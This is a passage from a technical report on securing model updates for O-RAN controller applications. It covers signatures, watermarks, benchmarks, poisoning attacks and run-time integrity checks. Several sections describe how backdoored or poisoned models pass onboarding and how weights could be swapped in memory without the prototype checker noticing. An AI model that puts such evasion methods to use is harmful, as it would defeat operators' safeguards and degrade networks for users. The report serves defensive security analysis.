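| A trusted service tests the behaviour | Not included; the provider certifies the package and the operator tests it for known vulnerabilities |
| The SMO verifies the provider's signature | Mandatory |
| The operator adds its own signature | Mandatory, before the package enters the catalogue |
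| Someone verifies both signatures at deployment | Mandatory; the cloud platform does this when it starts the application |
| The controller verifies the package again at registration | Not included |

Registration in version 9.1 lets the controller identify which xApp is calling. The xApp presents a token from the SMO, creates a key pair, and proves that it holds the private key. The controller assigns it an identifier, and the operator's certificate authority issues a certificate containing that identifier. The certificate does not identify the model the xApp is using, and it stays valid if someone replaces the model.

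Version 9.1 also requires the package to be cryptographically bound to one operator, so a package prepared for another operator will not start. Protection against rollback attacks is weaker. The cloud platform must prevent unauthorised returns to vulnerable versions of its own software, but rollback protection for applications is only recommended. An old xApp with two valid signatures might therefore start again unless the operator adds expiring update metadata.

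O-RAN ALLIANCE (2026) cites version 14 of the alliance's text, from February 2026, and lists AI security among the mandatory categories, including model integrity, secure data sourcing and the prevention of data poisoning. The same list includes adversarial training, model splitting and differential privacy but does not specify which models need which techniques, so an operator could not use it as an acceptance test. The alliance also says that supply-chain protection needs further specification.

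Checks on a running application are still only proposed. Alimohammadi and colleagues found no requirement for them even in version 15. An alliance study mentions comparing digests at run time as a possible requirement, but raises doubts about whether this is feasible.

### A new model inside an approved application

Updates to an application must follow the same security rules as the original package, according to ETSI. Whether a new model counts as such an update depends on how it arrives:

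| How the new model arrives | Does the package change? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In a new version of the application package | Yes | The signatures, the operator's test and the check at deployment all apply again |
| From a model store, while the application stays installed | No | The package rules do not clearly apply |
| Through training inside the running application | No | No new file passes through the SMO at all |

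Replacing a model without replacing the application that uses it is becoming easier. O-RAN ALLIANCE's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026) describes improved interfaces through which rApps can use model training and deployment services, and a new use case for storing models. Separate model updates make sense when the model changes every week and the application changes twice a year, but 50 of the 52 weekly models could then arrive without a new application package.

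The model-integrity requirement that the alliance now lists should rule out a tampered model from the store, but not a poisoned one.

The operator can close this gap in its contracts by treating any change to a model's root digest as an application update. The xApp's loader would reject a model without the operator's signed test result, as the forecasting servers do. If an application learns while running, it should save each new version of its model as a candidate for testing and keep using the approved one.

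### What signatures leave open

Katsis and colleagues base their critique on the fact that a signature authenticates the signer. If the build was already compromised, as at SolarWinds, the trusted service would sign the attacker's code along with the rest. But a signature also shows that the package has not changed since signing, so they go too far in saying that it shows nothing about the software's integrity.

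They also object that the proposal never defines the behavioural checks. A trusted service could pass the xApp after checking only that it starts and answers messages in the right format. For a steering model, a useful test would need recorded traffic, a limit on harmful handovers, and cases such as a full stadium. Without common requirements, two services could approve the same xApp after very different tests.

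*Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025) cites a US government review that acknowledged that dormant functions and backdoors often escape detection at onboarding and can be exploited later.

The third objection is that nobody re-examines the SMO's decision. Katsis and colleagues want the trusted service to keep verifying an xApp for as long as it is in use. For example, if researchers discovered a new kind of backdoor, the service could retest every xApp it had approved. This would also make the service a more attractive target, because an attacker who controlled it could approve harmful xApps for many operators. The operator's own tests and limits should therefore not depend on the service's decisions.

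### Benchmark data and watermarks

For models, Katsis and colleagues suggest that vendors supply benchmark datasets and a description of the training data. The operator would run the benchmark in a controlled environment, add difficult inputs of its own, and watch for changes after deployment.

A vendor's benchmark is good for finding installation errors. If the vendor says input 17 should give a forecast of 62% and the operator's copy gives 31%, something is wrong with the files, the configuration or the hardware. The benchmark cannot replace the operator's own hidden tests for poisoning, because a dishonest vendor can leave out the cases that would expose a backdoor.

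Another suggestion is a watermark, a secret pattern of behaviour that the vendor trains into the model. For example, the vendor might train the steering model to forecast a load of exactly 37% for each of 20 secret inputs that never occur in real traffic. An unrelated model might give that answer for one of them by chance, but almost certainly not for all 20, so the operator can use the inputs to recognise the vendor's model.

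Katsis and colleagues say a watermark can also reveal unauthorised changes. This works if someone substitutes a different model or retrains the old one heavily. But an attacker who edits a few weights to add a backdoor may leave the model's answers to the 20 secret inputs unchanged. And if the training data was poisoned, the vendor will put its genuine watermark on a poisoned model.

| What happened | Digest in the vendor's signed manifest | Watermark | Vendor's benchmark |
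|---|---|---|---|
| Someone substituted another model | Reveals it | Reveals it | Probably reveals it |
| Someone edited a few weights to add a backdoor | Reveals it | May miss it | May miss it |
| Someone poisoned the training data | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it unless the benchmark contains the trigger |
| The operator compressed the model | Cannot link the new file to the original | May still identify the model | Shows how much accuracy fell |

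A watermark is thus most useful when the operator has no matching digest, either because compression changed the files or because the model runs on someone else's machine. However, a watermark works like a harmless backdoor, so a backdoor scanner could flag it. The vendor would have to tell the test team about it, and anyone who then learned the secret inputs could train another model to imitate the watermark.

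### How a false forecast fills a cell

Katsis and colleagues use traffic steering as an example of what a compromised model can do. An xApp uses a model to forecast the load on each cell and moves phones away from cells forecast to be crowded. If the compromised model forecasts congestion in quiet cells, the xApp sends their users to cells that are already full.

Take three overlapping cells that can each serve 200 active phones at full speed. The xApp moves five phones a second from the cell with the highest forecast to the one with the lowest:

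| Cell | Phones now | Actual load | Forecast by a sound model | Forecast by the compromised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 75% | 76% | 76% |
| B | 190 | 95% | 96% | 30% |
| C | 60 | 30% | 31% | 96% |

The xApp would move phones from B to C with a sound model, but the compromised one makes it move them from C to B. After 12 seconds, C is empty and B has 250 phones, which get 80% of full speed on average. If the model keeps giving false forecasts and all the phones are within range of B, the xApp then empties A as well. After 42 seconds, all 400 phones are on B, which was built for 200, even though A and C still work.

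The operator has several opportunities to prevent this. The table assumes that the model is part of the application package:

| Stage | Check | Model altered after the vendor signed it | Model poisoned during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival at the SMO | Vendor's signature | Stops it | Misses it |
| Operator's test | Replay of recorded traffic, including crowded evenings | Stops it if the replay sets off the fault | The same |
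| Deployment | Vendor's and operator's signatures | Stops changes made in the catalogue | Misses it |
| Registration | Token and certificate | Misses it | Misses it |
| Canary release in a few districts | Comparison of forecast and measured load | Stops it if the fault appears there | The same |
| Live operation | Measured load of the target cell before each handover | Blocks the harmful handovers | The same |

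The last check can be built without knowing how the model works. A small program between the xApp and the cells could refuse any handover to a cell whose measured load exceeds 85%, which would protect cell B from the start. After 20 refusals in a minute, the program could disconnect the xApp and let the base stations choose cells by signal strength. Comparing a cell's load with the limit takes far less than the 10 milliseconds that the fastest xApp loop takes.

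Permissions can limit the damage further. The mandatory rules let an operator restrict an xApp to certain parts of the network, so a steering xApp on trial in 20 cells should not have permission to move phones anywhere else.

The limit program fails if the attacker also falsifies the measurements. The faster controller must check that incoming values are valid, for example that they lie within a set range, but a false load of 30% would pass this check. The cell forecaster's second source, the number of connected phones, helps here too, because a cell that reports 30% load with 250 active phones should trigger an alarm. Katsis and colleagues similarly recommend comparing measurements from several radio units.

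### Attacks on data and applications

An attacker may be able to poison a steering model without breaking into the network. *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (2022) describes how compromised phones could send manipulated signals that cause the models to make errors in detecting anomalies and estimating the quality that users experience. The system stores the signals and the wrong results and later retrains the models on them, so the new models make errors about honest users too. The attacker needs to know the model's internals to calculate the most effective signals, which makes the attack harder for an outsider.

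*Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* (2024) considers a malicious xApp because it costs an attacker much less than setting up fake network equipment or jamming signals. The paper assumes that the xApp can read and write the database shared by applications on the near-real-time controller, citing an O-RAN Alliance study that noted missing access controls on such databases. Version 9.1 of the requirements now makes these controls mandatory. An xApp with a legitimate reason to write to the database could still enter false values, so the operator should limit each xApp's write access to the records it produces.

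Sapavath, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN*, tested an attack through the shared database on a laboratory network. Their xApp used a model to classify radio interference so that the network could respond to it. They altered the stored data slightly and measured how the model's accuracy and the network's capacity changed. Even small alterations significantly reduced the accuracy, which they warn can directly affect the performance of the whole network.

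The model in that experiment was genuine and unaltered, so no signature check or acceptance test would have prevented the errors. The experiment cannot show how often a poisoned update would pass onboarding or how many calls it would drop. But if the altered data stayed in the database and the operator retrained the model on it, an attack on one day's inputs would produce a poisoned update. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) also warns that data poisoning can weaken a controller's functions for a long time.

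Models used to protect the network can also fail. Katsis and colleagues cite an experiment in which a neural network monitored the link between the radio and distributed units. When the attackers changed the length of their timing attack and the pauses between attempts, the model completely failed to detect it. An operator that updates such a model should test it on attacks with altered timing as well as on recordings of earlier attacks.

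### Why the check belongs at loading

Alimohammadi and colleagues built a prototype that checks an xApp while it runs. The controller sends a random number, and a small agent in the xApp computes a digest of that number and the program code in memory. The controller does the same calculation with a trusted copy of the code and compares the results. Because the number changes each time, an attacker cannot replay an old answer.

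The test xApp was about 10 MB and ran on an ordinary desktop processor. One complete check took less than 40 milliseconds on average with each of four hash functions. The averages cover 49 rounds and exclude the first, which was slightly slower. SHA-256 was the most suitable for frequent checks, and SHA-512 took about twice as long.

That is fast for an occasional check but too slow for one at every prediction:

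| When the check runs | Share of time needed, at 40 milliseconds per check |
|---|---|
| Before each prediction, every 10 milliseconds | 400%, so the xApp could never keep up |
| Before each prediction, every 100 milliseconds | 40% |
| Once a minute | 0.07% |
| Once, at loading | 40 milliseconds in total |

If checking time is proportional to model size, a 1 GB model would take up to four seconds to check. Repeating the check would also add little protection, because the files on disk no longer matter once the model is in memory. An attacker who can change the xApp's memory may be able to change the agent too, and make it compute the digest from a clean copy.

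The prototype detected changes to existing program code and the injection of new code, but missed changes elsewhere in memory. Programs normally keep model weights, like other data, outside the areas that hold executable code, so an attacker could replace the steering model in memory while the prototype continued to report that the xApp was intact. The prototype left out writable memory because its contents can change legitimately. For a model that does not learn while running, the xApp could keep the weights in read-only memory and include them in the digest.

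The check at loading should therefore cover every model file, with occasional checks afterwards. Alimohammadi and colleagues suggest staggering the later checks and starting with the most important xApps, because many checks at once could slow the controller. They have not yet tested the method with several xApps or heavy traffic. When a check fails, the controller could disconnect the xApp from the control loop or reduce its permissions while the operator investigates.

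Digests also need to be combined with other defences. In *Toward a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN*, Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues divide the threats to a running controller into those affecting messages, data and control logic, and build a detector for each. The order to move a phone into a full cell can be a correctly formed message from an unaltered xApp, so a check on messages alone would let it through.

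### What operators have asked for

Operators have published more about what they want from vendors than about how they update models in live networks. A list of priorities published by Deutsche Telekom includes secure interfaces on the faster controller, authentication and authorisation of xApps, and protected event logs for the SMO. These logs would help an operator trace a harmful update.

In early 2025 the O-RAN ALLIANCE asked its member operators about their deployment priorities. The six security priorities it reports include encrypted connections, certificate management across vendors, and a programme for certifying products, but none specifically concerns model updates. The alliance interprets the answers as a sign that operators are moving from evaluating open radio networks to deploying them.

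The certification programme will not fill this gap soon. The alliance planned 2026 test specifications for the radio unit, the distributed unit and the SMO, and had published the one for the radio unit by July. A certified radio unit may still receive commands from an xApp whose model nobody has tested. Nokia employees helped write the paper on run-time checks, but it describes a research prototype, not a product operators can buy.

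Until common tests exist, an operator has to decide what evidence to demand from each vendor. *Towards a Zero-Trust Supply-Chain Assurance Rubric for O-RAN RIC Applications* (Chiu, 2026) proposes onboarding levels that combine the O-RAN Alliance's security rules with software inventories and SLSA-style provenance. An operator could accept a low level for an rApp that only draws charts and require a high one for an xApp that moves phones between cells. Chiu worked through three example cases but has not tried the levels in a live network or tested whether two reviewers would assign the same level to the same application.
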